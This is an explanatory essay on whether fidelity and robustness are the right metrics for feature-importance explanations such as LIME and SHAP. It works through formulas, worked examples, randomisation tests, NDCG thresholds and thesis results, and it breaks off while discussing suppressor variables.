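# Are fidelity and robustness the best metrics for feature-importance explanations?

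## What feature-importance explanations are, and what fidelity and robustness measure

A feature-importance explanation, often called a feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. If a model scores loan applications on income, debt, age and postcode, the explanation has four numbers, and a large negative number for debt means that the applicant's debt substantially lowered the score. The method that computes these numbers is called an explainer, and the two best known are LIME and SHAP.

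People want feature-importance explanations because nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a large neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, mention uses such as debugging, monitoring and auditing models, and deciding whether to follow or contest a model's recommendation. These explanations have a narrow task, splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this attribution and distinguish it from interpretability, which is a property of the model, and from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world.

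An explainer returns a list even when the list is bad, so users need a way to grade it. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) proposes high faithfulness, low sensitivity and low complexity as desirable properties. The first two are the usual metrics, under the names fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches the model, and robustness, which is how well the explanation holds steady when little has changed. Each term covers several different measurements, and it is hard to understand why without first knowing where the numbers come from.

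### How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still be roughly linear close to one input. LIME first rewrites the input as a row of on/off switches, one for each thing a person could recognise: a word that is present or absent, a patch of an image that is visible or greyed out. It then makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of switches turned off, and runs the model $f$ on every copy. Copies close to the original input $x$ get more weight, according to

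$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls away. Last, LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the copies by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z'$ is the row of switches that belongs to copy $z$, with a cap on how many features may have a non-zero weight. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. In the paper's opening illustration a model predicts flu, and LIME gives sneezing and headache positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues admit a limit to this: if the model bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

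SHAP has a different ancestry. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. Here the players are features and the profit is the prediction. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in some order, and noting how far the output moves as each arrives. The movement depends on which features are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For feature $i$ out of a set $F$,

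$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once $v$ is fixed, this is the only additive explanation with three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction; a missing feature contributes zero; and if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall.

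The theorem does not specify $v$. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so the missing value has to be replaced somehow. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features, then suggest simpler approximations that treat the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey say that how to handle missing features is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, because filling them in from a reference and conditioning on the known ones give the same result only when the features are independent. Exact computation is also slow, since the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, estimates the values with a LIME-style regression whose weights Lundberg and Lee chose so that it yields Shapley values.

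### One prediction, three explanations

Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and we want to explain its prediction at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, which is 1.00. We use 0 as the baseline, the value that stands in for a removed feature.

One of the simplest explainers is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Here the gradient is $(1, 0)$, because a tiny change in $x_1$ changes the output by the same amount, while a tiny change in $x_2$ has no effect since $x_2$ is still the smaller number.

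Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ is added first, it raises the output to 0.99, and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.01. The averages are $(1.00+0.01)/2 = 0.505$ for $x_1$ and $(0+0.99)/2 = 0.495$ for $x_2$.

A third approach is to remove each feature on its own and record how much the output drops. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 1.00 to 0.99, and removing $x_2$ leaves it at 1.00, so the importance scores are $(0.01, 0)$.

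The gradient gives $x_1$ all of the importance, the Shapley value gives it slightly more than half, and single removal gives it almost none. All three are calculated correctly. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, the Shapley value is a fair split of the whole output, and single removal measures how much the output would fall if one feature were removed while the other stayed. The question "How much did this feature matter?" could mean any of these.

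LIME does not settle the choice between the Shapley and single-removal answers, because its own answer depends on $\sigma$. The two switches have four combinations, with outputs 1.00 (both on), 1.00 (only $x_1$ on), 0.99 (only $x_2$ on) and 0 (both off). A linear fit that weights the four equally, with no cap on features, gives $(0.505, 0.495)$, the Shapley answer. As $\sigma$ shrinks until the both-off copy counts for almost nothing, the fit approaches $(0.01, 0)$, the single-removal answer. Someone who leaves $\sigma$ at its default has chosen an answer between the two, probably without knowing it.

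Explanations often disagree in practice too, not only in contrived cases like a near-tie under a maximum. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Measures of fidelity

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Many papers call it faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observed in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the field had no standard definition of it, and that each group devised tests for its own method. Most evaluations use tests from three families.

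Surrogate accuracy applies when the explanation is itself a small model $g$ that can make predictions. It is the share of $N$ test inputs on which $g$ and $f$ decide alike,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[g(z_k)=f(z_k)\bigr].$$

For numerical outputs, squared error replaces the count, and LIME's loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a squared error restricted to the neighbourhood of one input. In the example above, the Shapley values give the linear model $0.505z_1+0.495z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ indicate whether each feature is on. This model is exactly right when both features are on or both are off, but it is wrong by 0.495 when only one is on, and no linear model fits a maximum much better.

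Deletion tests need only a ranking. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, worked with image classifiers: they removed pixels from most to least important and plotted the model's confidence as it fell. If the ranking is good, confidence collapses early and the area under the curve is small. Write $x^{(j)}$ for the input after the $j$ top-ranked of its $n$ features have gone to the baseline. In the notation of Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, the area is

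$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} f\bigl(x^{(j)}\bigr).$$

Petsiuk and colleagues scale the horizontal axis from 0 to 1, which makes the score easier to interpret. In an example from Hama and colleagues, a photograph of an albatross has a deletion score of 0.27, meaning that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird altogether. An insertion test instead adds pixels to a blurred image, and a large area under the curve is good. Dai and colleagues use a variant of the deletion test in which they add random noise to every feature *outside* the top $k$ and measure how much the predicted probability changes. They reason that noise in unimportant features should not change it much.

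If a model's outputs are not probabilities, the curve may not run from near one to near zero, so the score needs an adjustment. Hama and colleagues compare the curve with a straight line from $f(x)$ to the baseline output $f(x')$, whose area in the same units is $\frac{n+1}{2}(f(x)+f(x'))$. If the model has no interactions between features, the area for a random ordering equals the line's area on average, but with interactions it may not. In the max example, the better deletion order gives $1.00+0.99+0=1.99$ and the worse one gives 2.00, while the straight line gives 1.50, so even the best possible ranking scores worse than the line. This happens because either input alone keeps the output high, so removing one barely changes it.

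Hama and colleagues also show that ranking features by their correct Shapley values does not always give the best insertion score. In their example, three features have separate effects of 3, 2 and 1 on the output, and the first two share an interaction effect of $-1.5$. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, but inserting features in that order scores 11, while swapping the last two scores 11.5. They conclude that Shapley values and the insertion test weight interactions differently, and that neither is wrong. The Shapley order does score best for logistic regression and any other increasing function of an additive model.

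A third measure takes account of the sizes in the list as well as the ranking. Ancona and colleagues, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, describe it, set a subset $S$ of the features to zero, sum the attributions of that subset, and compute the correlation over many subsets:

$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f\bigl(x[x_S=0]\bigr)\Bigr).$$

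Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any perturbation $I$, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester picks. Their *infidelity* is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The term $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that the explanation $\Phi$ implies for the perturbation, and the other term is the actual change in the model's output. A score of zero is perfect. In this formula, $\Phi$ gives the change in output per unit of input. If an explanation's values are already in units of output, as Shapley values are, the first term is the sum of the values for the removed features.

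The table shows the scores for the explanations of the max example. The correlation is computed over all three non-empty subsets of the features, and infidelity by removing one feature at random.

| Explanation | Deletion area (low is good) | Correlation (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 0) | 1.99 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Shapley values (0.505, 0.495) | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
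| Single removal (0.01, 0) | 1.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

The deletion test cannot separate the three lists, because all of them put $x_1$ first. The Shapley values score best on correlation, which ignores scale and so gives $(1,0)$ and $(0.01,0)$ the same score, although one is a hundred times the other. Single removal scores best on infidelity, as expected when the test also uses single removal as its perturbation; a different perturbation would change the score. To keep track of such differences, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a fidelity measure into the comparison inputs it generates, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the results. Most criteria combine them with a mean, and others with a Pearson correlation. Two papers that both report "faithfulness" may differ in all three parts.

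### Robustness, and the four things the word covers

Robustness is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter has changed. The most common version concerns small changes to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input within a small ball $B_\epsilon(x)$ around the input:

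$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{y\in B_\epsilon(x)}\frac{\lVert\Phi(f,x)-\Phi(f,y)\rVert}{\lVert x-y\rVert}.$$

Yeh and colleagues drop the denominator and call the result max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert.$$

Max-sensitivity is more practical than the Lipschitz ratio for networks built from ReLU units. These networks join flat pieces at sharp corners, where the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, and random sampling is enough to estimate it.

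The max example has such a corner. Moving the input from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1.00)$, a distance of about 0.014, leaves the output at 1.00. The gradient explanation flips from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a change a hundred times as large as the step. The Shapley values go from $(0.505,0.495)$ to $(0.495,0.505)$, a change as large as the step. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the same sort of jump in a real classifier. It predicted the same breed of dog for two photographs that a person could barely tell apart, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the explanations were strikingly different. Dai and colleagues average over random noise instead of searching for the worst neighbour, so a rare flip affects their measure much less than it would affect a maximum.

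An explainer's robustness score depends partly on the model being explained. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves lower bounds on the robustness of several explainers, including SHAP, in terms of how smooth the prediction function is near the input. A poor score can therefore come from a model whose predictions change sharply between nearby inputs, and whether an explanation of such a model should be stable is a separate question.

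LIME draws a fresh random set of copies at each call, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different lists even when the input hasn't changed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes it as unstable by design for this reason. Ribeiro and colleagues had thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies carry little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Sampled versions of SHAP have the same problem, although the exact Shapley values for the max example are the same every time. Lundberg and Lee plotted the spread of 200 repeated estimates at each sample size for both Kernel SHAP and LIME. This kind of instability is the easiest to explain, because it is ordinary estimation error and more samples will shrink it.

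Robustness can also mean stability under retraining. An explanation is robust in this sense if it stays nearly the same when a team refits its model on next year's data, or on a different random half of this year's, and gets nearly the same predictions. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* includes changes to the model, the input and the explainer's settings among the ways to test robustness. If retraining turned $\max(x_1,x_2)$ into $\max(x_1,\,1.02x_2)$, the output at $(1.00,0.99)$ would rise by about 1% and the gradient explanation would switch from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Both explanations may be accurate, since the model changed.

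The remaining sense of robustness is resistance to deliberate manipulation. Someone may alter an input so that the explanation changes but the prediction doesn't, as Ghorbani and colleagues did using image changes that a viewer could not see. Someone may also tamper with the model. Dai and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models whose openly unfair behaviour LIME and SHAP failed to reveal. Max-sensitivity, which measures the worst case over nearby inputs, gives some protection against altered inputs but none against a tampered model, whose explanations can be stable and still wrong. Calling an explainer "robust" is therefore of little use without saying what changed.

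### How the two metrics come apart

An explainer that returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every input to every two-feature model is perfectly robust in all four senses, but it contains no information about any model. Its max-sensitivity and Lipschitz estimate are both zero, it gives the same list on every run and after every retraining, and no attacker can change that list. Yeh and colleagues point out more generally that the explanation that minimises sensitivity is a constant.

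Fidelity tests catch this explainer, but not at every input. At $(1.00, 0.00)$ the gradient, the Shapley values and single removal all give $(1,0)$, and under single removals the constant list has an infidelity of 0.25 while theirs is zero. At $(1.00, 0.99)$ its infidelity is 0.245, the same to three decimals as that of the Shapley values. Near a tie, then, a constant even split can score as well as a nearly even split computed from the model. Averaging infidelity over many varied inputs is the obvious protection.

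Some of the literature treats robustness as part of fidelity, and the constant list helps show what that view leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should therefore be similar when the decisions are similar *and* differ when the decisions differ. Lipschitz estimates and max-sensitivity check only the first requirement, so they do not detect that a constant list, which gives the same explanation for every input, completely fails the second.

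An explainer can also be more accurate than others while being less robust. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third explainer, LPI, on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough that the correct importance values are known. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three and, by two measures of distance from the correct values, the most accurate. This is one study of simple models, and it does not show that the two metrics inherently conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that modest smoothing, which averages an explanation over nearby inputs, often improves both fidelity and robustness.

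### Fidelity and plausibility

People easily mistake a third quality, plausibility, for fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it encourages unfounded confidence when there are legal consequences.

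They therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality must play no part in a test of fidelity. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only compare it with their own expectations. Petsiuk and colleagues had a similar worry about grading image explanations against boxes that people draw around objects. A classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it. An explanation that highlights the road would then be correct but score poorly, because the road is outside the box around the car.

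Plausibility tests have nonetheless been used to argue for popular explainers. Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide the credit among three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men got five, four and zero questions right, for a profit of five dollars. SHAP's division, which by the formula above is 3, 2 and 0, was much closer to the participants' than those of rival methods were. Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that do not clearly distinguish the two qualities. The criticism seems fair, though less damaging here than elsewhere, since the participants knew the rule that produced the payout and were not guessing at a hidden model. The experiment supports the claim that Shapley values match a common idea of fair credit.

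Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without having fidelity to the model. They imagine an explainer for text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

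## The case for fidelity and robustness as the two core metrics

An explanation that misrepresents the model can harm the people who act on it. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the explanation attributes the decision to her debt. She spends a year paying off the debt, applies again and is rejected again. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood sees the same explanation and finds nothing wrong. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) lists unfaithful or unreliable explanations as one of two major risks in explaining neural networks, because they can lead people to harmful actions and erode trust in the system. Developers can also build biased models whose bias LIME and SHAP fail to reveal, so testing explanations matters most when the model's supplier has a reason to conceal bias.

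The argument for robustness is that nobody can rely on an explanation that shifts without cause. If the model, the input and the question all stay the same, there is only one correct list, so two runs that give different lists cannot both be right. Write $\phi$ for the correct list, which nobody knows, and $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ for the lists from the two runs. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert\Phi_1-\phi\rVert+\lVert\Phi_2-\phi\rVert\;\ge\;\lVert\Phi_1-\Phi_2\rVert,$$

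so at least one of the lists is off by half the distance between them or more. The right-hand side needs no knowledge of $\phi$, which means that instability puts a minimum on the error even where nobody can check the answer. The same reasoning covers small changes to the input, provided the correct list barely moves between the two inputs. It does not work in reverse, as the constant list showed.

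There is also a practical argument. López González (2024), in *Metodología de validación de explicaciones generadas mediante técnicas de IAX post-hoc*, a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Madrid, chose fidelity and robustness because a computer can calculate both objectively for any prediction problem, without knowing the correct explanation in advance. Experts could instead judge the explanations, but qualified experts are scarce, and they can only draw on what people already know, so an explanation that reveals something new scores worse. User studies need new participants for each audience. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* makes a similar case for standard, unbiased metrics and provides open Python code for a set of them, designed for LIME-type explanations. A team can rerun such code every time it retrains its model, while repeating a user study that often would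 be hard.

Supporters of the two metrics accept that users matter, but they argue that an explanation must first reflect the model. If a feature list from LIME or SHAP does not, presenting it clearly makes little difference. Elia and colleagues treat explanations that users cannot understand as a separate risk, to be tested with surveys and focus groups. They would prefer developers to avoid this risk by using interpretable models wherever possible.

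### A score that combines the two

*MQG4AI* is a preprint that proposes a template for planning high-risk AI systems with the EU's AI Act in mind. The template consists of "quality gates", checkpoints at which a team records and tests its design decisions. One gate gives LIME or SHAP explanations a score from 0 to 1, using a method from López González and García-Cuesta (2024), in *On the transferability of local model-agnostic explanations of machine learning models*. Both of them are also among the authors of *MQG4AI*. The calculation goes as follows:

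1. Train the model, explain its predictions on test data, and average the explanations into one list of feature importances.
2. Shuffle the class labels in the training data, train a second model on them, and explain that one.
3. Explain a third model, whose parameters are random.
4. Compare the lists from steps 2 and 3 with the original. Fidelity is 1 if the explanations pass both tests by changing enough, and 0 otherwise.
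5. Train and explain the model again on several slightly different splits of the data, and measure how similar the importance rankings are. The result, between 0 and 1, is the robustness.
6. Multiply fidelity by robustness.

Multiplying fidelity by robustness correctly gives the constant list a score of 0, because the list does not change when the model does and so has a fidelity of 0. For explanations that pass both tests, the score is just their robustness. A score of 0.93 therefore means that the explanations passed the tests and are fairly stable, but it does not measure how closely they match the model.

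As a rule of thumb, Elia and colleagues suggest that a score above 0.8 is good and one above 0.9 is "pretty good". If the score is lower, they advise the team to generate new explanations, possibly after changing the data, the model or the explainer.

They also state two assumptions, both open to doubt. The first is that if the explanations pass the fidelity tests, their average represents them well. But if a model relies on income for half of the applicants and on debt for the other half, the average is an even split that describes none of them. López González acknowledges that averaging can lose information about particular cases, and a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case. The second assumption is that explanations that are stable across splits will also be stable when the data changes. López González trained on a random 80% of the data each time, so two training sets share,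 on average, 80% of their rows. Next year's applicants could differ from this year's by much more than those training sets differ from each other.

Elia and colleagues chose fidelity and robustness because both appear often in the literature, measure complementary qualities, and suit many types of explanation. The first reason is weak, since a metric may be popular only because it is easy to compute. They acknowledge that, for both metrics, "the question of whether they are the optimal way to evaluate explanation remains". They make the narrower claim that the score can compare the quality of feature-importance explanations in any domain.

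### Randomisation tests and their critics

The fidelity half of the score is based on randomisation tests, which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a feature-importance explanation that highlights the important pixels in an image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and separately trained classifiers on shuffled labels. If a map looks the same after either change, it cannot depend on what the model learned. Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation. Its maps barely changed when the upper layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the model at all. Such maps are highly plausible, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for predicting "bird", so visual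 inspection would probably not have revealed the problem.

Failing a test is therefore informative if the test is sound, but passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. For example, an explainer could shuffle a fixed set of importance values among the features, using the model's parameters as the random seed. It would give the same list for the same model and a different list when the parameters change, so it would pass both tests even though its explanations contain no usable information about the model.

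Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned the failures as well, arguing in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks had confounded the original experiments. If an image contains a single bright digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so correct explanations of the two would look alike. Using simple tasks they designed themselves, they showed that some of the original conclusions may reflect the tasks rather than faults in the explainers. Tabular data can cause the same problem. If income is in euros and age is in years, a network with random weights will respond mostly to income because the numbers are larger. If the trained network also relies on income, an accurate explainer ranks it first for both networks and may fail the test for doing so.

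Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found two further problems with randomisation tests. First, uninformative maps that resemble random noise easily score well, because noise never looks like the original map. Second, when randomisation starts at the output, the lower layers are still intact, so the parts of the network with large activations are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output. A correct explanation should then change only partly, so a test that rewards the largest change will favour the wrong methods. Binder and colleagues concluded that randomisation tests are inadequate for ranking explanation methods.

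Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages each explanation over many noisy copies of the input before the comparison, so that noise in the explanations affects the result less. The other randomises the whole model at once and checks whether the explanation has become more complex, which reduces bias by avoiding the need to measure the similarity of two maps. Even with these repairs, passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the model.

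López González guards her version of the tests against pure noise by explaining each model twice under identical conditions and using the similarity of the two lists as the reference. An explainer that returns random numbers fails because its lists disagree as much before the randomisation as after it. The seeded shuffle still passes because it returns exactly the same list each time for an unchanged model.

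Her version also has two weaknesses. First, support vector machines and XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, have no random starting weights to restore, so for these models her parameter test uses a model trained on shuffled labels instead. This nearly repeats the label test. Second, she uses statistical significance to decide whether an explanation has changed enough, comparing the ten similarities from reruns with the ten from randomised models. A small difference can be highly significant if it is consistent. On one of her datasets, five of the six tests of LIME gave a p-value of 0.000183, which the test she used returns when all ten numbers in one group are larger than all ten in the other, however small the gap.

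### What a ranking similarity of 0.8 means

For the robustness half, Elia and colleagues use normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, a measure of how well one ranking matches another. It gives more weight to the top of the list, on the reasoning that users care most about the most important features. López González calculates it as

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}}.$$

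To compare two explanations, we rank the features by the second and let $r_i$ be the importance that the first gives to the feature in place $i$. IDCG is the DCG when the features are in the first explanation's own order, so dividing DCG by IDCG gives a perfect match a score of 1.

Consider a model with five features whose importances are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Ranking them in the right order gives a DCG of 0.764. If a second explanation swaps the top two, the DCG falls to 0.653 and the NDCG is $0.653/0.764=0.855$. This is good by the rule of thumb, even though the two explanations disagree about which feature matters most, and the loan applicant may remember only that feature.

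The table shows more cases, along with the results for a second model whose features matter almost equally.

| Second explanation's ranking | Importances 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | Importances 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top two swapped | 0.855 | 0.99 |
| Random order, on average | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Complete reversal | 0.61 | 0.91 |

NDCG runs from 0 to 1 in principle, but in these examples it cannot get close to 0, because every feature adds to the sum wherever it is ranked, and even last place out of five has a weight of 0.39. For the first model, a score of 0.8 is only just above the average for random orders, and 36 of the 120 possible orders score higher. For the second model, a complete reversal counts as "pretty good". The seeded shuffle would score about 0.77 with the first set of importances and 0.95 with the second.

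The linear gain, in which $r_i$ enters the sum directly, is not the cause. Search engines often use the steeper gain $2^{r_i}-1$, but the two are nearly proportional for importances below 1. With the steeper gain, the values in the first column would be 1.00, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.59.

The obvious reply is to keep NDCG and set the threshold against a random order. The average for random orders is easy to calculate: it is the mean importance multiplied by the sum of the weights $1/\log_2(i+1)$, divided by IDCG. In the first example, that is $0.2\times 2.948/0.764=0.77$. The score can then be rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is still 1:

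$$\frac{\mathrm{NDCG}-\mathrm{chance}}{1-\mathrm{chance}}.$$

On this scale, swapping the top two features scores 0.36, the old threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.12, and a complete reversal scores −0.70. The seeded shuffle averages 0, as expected. A stricter team could require each comparison to score higher than 95% of random orders, which means an NDCG of about 0.99 for the first model.

This seems to answer the complaint about the threshold adequately, and it takes almost no compute. A single cut-off cannot serve every dataset, because the chance level depends on the number of features and on how unequal their importances are. A random order averages an NDCG of 0.59 if one feature out of five has all the importance, but about 0.18 if one out of 191 does. An NDCG of 0.7 could therefore be worse than chance on one dataset and very good on another.

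However, a baseline does not improve the fidelity half. An explainer's list could be almost entirely fixed but shift slightly and consistently with the model. The shift would be enough to pass a significance test, and the fixed part would keep the ranking stable across splits, so the explainer would score close to 1 with or without the correction for chance.

### How the metrics behave on real data

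López González's thesis applies these tests in practice, using two datasets. One has 275 samples from people with and without Covid-19, each described by 191 mass spectrometer measurements. The other is a well-known set of census records, with 14 variables and 48,842 people, for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. She trained XGBoost, a support vector machine and a small neural network on ten random splits of each dataset, and explained every model with LIME and SHAP.

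Every combination passed the randomisation tests on both datasets. She then ran a second fidelity test, which is not part of the *MQG4AI* score. Similar to the deletion test, it removes the top-ranked features, retrains the model, and checks whether performance drops further than after removing features at random. She also ran it in reverse, adding features back in order of importance. Deletion tests have their own problems, but this one gave different results for the two datasets. The explanations passed on the Covid data, although not cleanly, perhaps because many of the 191 measurements overlap. On the census data, the removal and addition results contradicted each other, and she judged that the explanations arguably failed, especially those from LIME.

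Yet on the census data, LIME's rankings were almost perfectly stable across splits. They were also nearly identical across the three types of model, with average NDCGs between 0.993 and 0.999, even though the models did not perform equally well. López González says this agreement may seem contradictory, and concludes that it is irrelevant if the explanations are unfaithful, so fidelity has to come first. These explanations would not pass her full procedure. But under the shorter score in *MQG4AI*, they would get a fidelity of 1 and a robustness close to 1, which counts as "pretty good".

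This is the most damaging evidence against the current score, though it is one result on one dataset, and nobody knows the correct importances for the census models. It is less damaging to the general case for the two metrics, because a better fidelity test revealed the failure. A defender can reasonably respond by building that test, or a graded measure of fidelity, into the score.

López González and García-Cuesta found in their published paper that SHAP explanations transferred to unseen data better than LIME's when the data was sparse, and that LIME's transferred better when the data was very dense. The type of model made no significant difference. There is some reason for caution about the result for dense data, because on the census set, the denser of the two in the thesis, LIME's explanations were stable but their fidelity was doubtful.

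López González also admits that she could not run the experiments needed to establish what counts as "high similarity", and that the verdict depends largely on who is judging. On the Covid data, for example, SHAP's rankings for XGBoost and the support vector machine had an average NDCG of 0.66, which she considers fairly consistent. With 191 features, this score may well be far above chance, but we can't tell without knowing the chance level. *MQG4AI* gave the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 eight months later, as a rule of thumb and without a derivation.

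*Automatización de Métodos de Validación de Explicaciones para Modelos de Aprendizaje Automático* (Rac Raican, 2025), a follow-up by another student of García-Cuesta's, tested whether robustness is related to model quality. Rac Raican expected explanations to become less stable as models got worse, because a model can be wrong in more ways than it can be right. She replaced growing shares of the training data in five datasets with random values, producing up to 1,500 models that ranged from very accurate to no better than guessing. Within each level of accuracy, she compared the explanations across 20 splits.

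As the models got worse, stability declined most visibly on the Covid data and a set of heart-disease records, with no clear pattern elsewhere. Even on the Covid data, stability with LIME rose for two of the three types of model. In most cases, the explanations also looked less and less like those of the best model. A team could therefore have stable explanations of a model that is barely better than chance.

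The metric may be part of the reason. A model that has learned little might spread importance more evenly across the features, and as the table above shows, even a random order scores very high when importances are nearly equal. Rac Raican used NDCG without correcting for chance, so a rise in the chance score could have hidden a real loss of stability. Rescaling her results against random orders would show whether that happened.

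## The case for judging explanations by what they say about the data and the world

Fidelity compares an explanation with the model, but many readers of explanations want to learn about the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a brain region that an explainer marks as important for predicting a disease. Most people will take that region to be a sign of the disease, or even a cause. A rejected loan applicant may likewise read a large negative score for debt as advice on how to become a safer borrower.

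Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list three such purposes: checking a model and its data for faults, discovering new scientific relationships, and finding things to change in the world. They argue that all three require information about how the data were generated, which explainers such as LIME and SHAP do not provide. If they are right, an explanation can match the model perfectly and still mislead its reader.

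### Suppressor variables

The best evidence for this view comes from suppressor variables. A suppressor is a feature that has no relation to the outcome, but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. Suppose we want to predict a signal $z$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, from two measurements:

$$x_1 = z + \eta,\qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is noise independent of $z$. The first measurement, $x_1$, is the signal plus this noise. The second, $x_2$, is only the noise, so on its own it predicts $z$ no better than chance. Yet the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly.

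Wilming and colleagues give a medical version in which a marker in the body rises with a disease. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. Let $z$ be $+1$ for ill patients and $-1$ for healthy ones, and let $\eta$ be $+1$ for men and $-1$ for women, with all four groups the same size. The model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the marker and diagnoses everyone correctly. For a linear model, the usual version of SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's distance from its average, and both averages are zero here.

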